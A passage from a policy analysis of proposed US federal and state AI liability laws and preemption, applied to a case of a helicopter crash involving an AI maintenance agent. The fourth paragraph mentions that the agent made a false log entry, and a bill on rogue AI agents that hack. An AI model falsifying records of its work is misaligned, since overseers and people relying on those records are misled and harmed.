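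The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, is the clearest attempt to narrow liability (U.S. Senate, 2025). To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that shape the model's behavior, and tell professionals about known failures. It would generally have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness.

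The bill would reward disclosure more than testing, because a developer cannot report a failure it never looked for. It does put some pressure on developers to test, since the model card must describe a developer's evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers do. VentureBeat expected industry to seek broader rights to redact the documents and public-interest groups to seek faster disclosure. The immunity would not apply to the maintenance agent, because the mechanics have no clients in the bill's sense. The bill also does not change other immunities, so *Boyle* would still apply.

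The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make it easier to sue AI developers. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for a claim. The bill could also weaken *Boyle*, because *Boyle* displaces state law and might not apply to a new federal claim, though a court could still read a similar defense into the statute. The families would also need to show that the bill covers them, since Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as covering harm to businesses or consumers.

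In October, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Hawley-Murphy bill is about hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), and its supporters argued that liability would give companies more incentive to stop rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The maintenance agent's false log entry would be hard to call hacking, because the agent already had permission to write to the log.

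The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside evaluators, without waiting for someone to be hurt. The evaluators would report on the developers' handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The requirement would apply whatever a developer's legal defenses, but evaluators focused on catastrophes might never test a maintenance log. Violations would lead to civil penalties, which do not compensate victims.

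### State laws and federal preemption

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has written two model state bills. One would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, but exempt integrators and cloud hosts (Future of Life Institute (2026)). The other would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model (Future of Life Institute). Although *Boyle* could still displace either bill, the second would help the helicopter families more, because two deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe.

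Illinois's SB 3444 takes the opposite approach and would limit frontier developers' liability for certain critical harms. To qualify, a developer would need a safety protocol that summarizes its testing procedures, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A state limit like this could also protect a military supplier, because injury claims against contractors generally rest on state law. But the helicopter crash would probably be too small for this bill to cover either.

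A federal law could preempt both kinds of state law. A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban on state rules for AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republican Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The pair's later FRONTIER Act preempts only new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risks.

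Preemption would affect injured people mainly if it also covered ordinary tort law. A draft statute by Ball would restrict state rules for developers but preserve generally applicable law, including the common law behind most injury claims. The Trump America AI Act has a general savings clause that may leave states substantial room, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The effect of the Senate plan described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) is harder to judge. The plan would reportedly override state AI laws and require developers to design against catastrophic risks. If it also displaced tort law without letting victims sue under the new duty, military suppliers could gain more protection than *Boyle* gives them.

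All these bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)).
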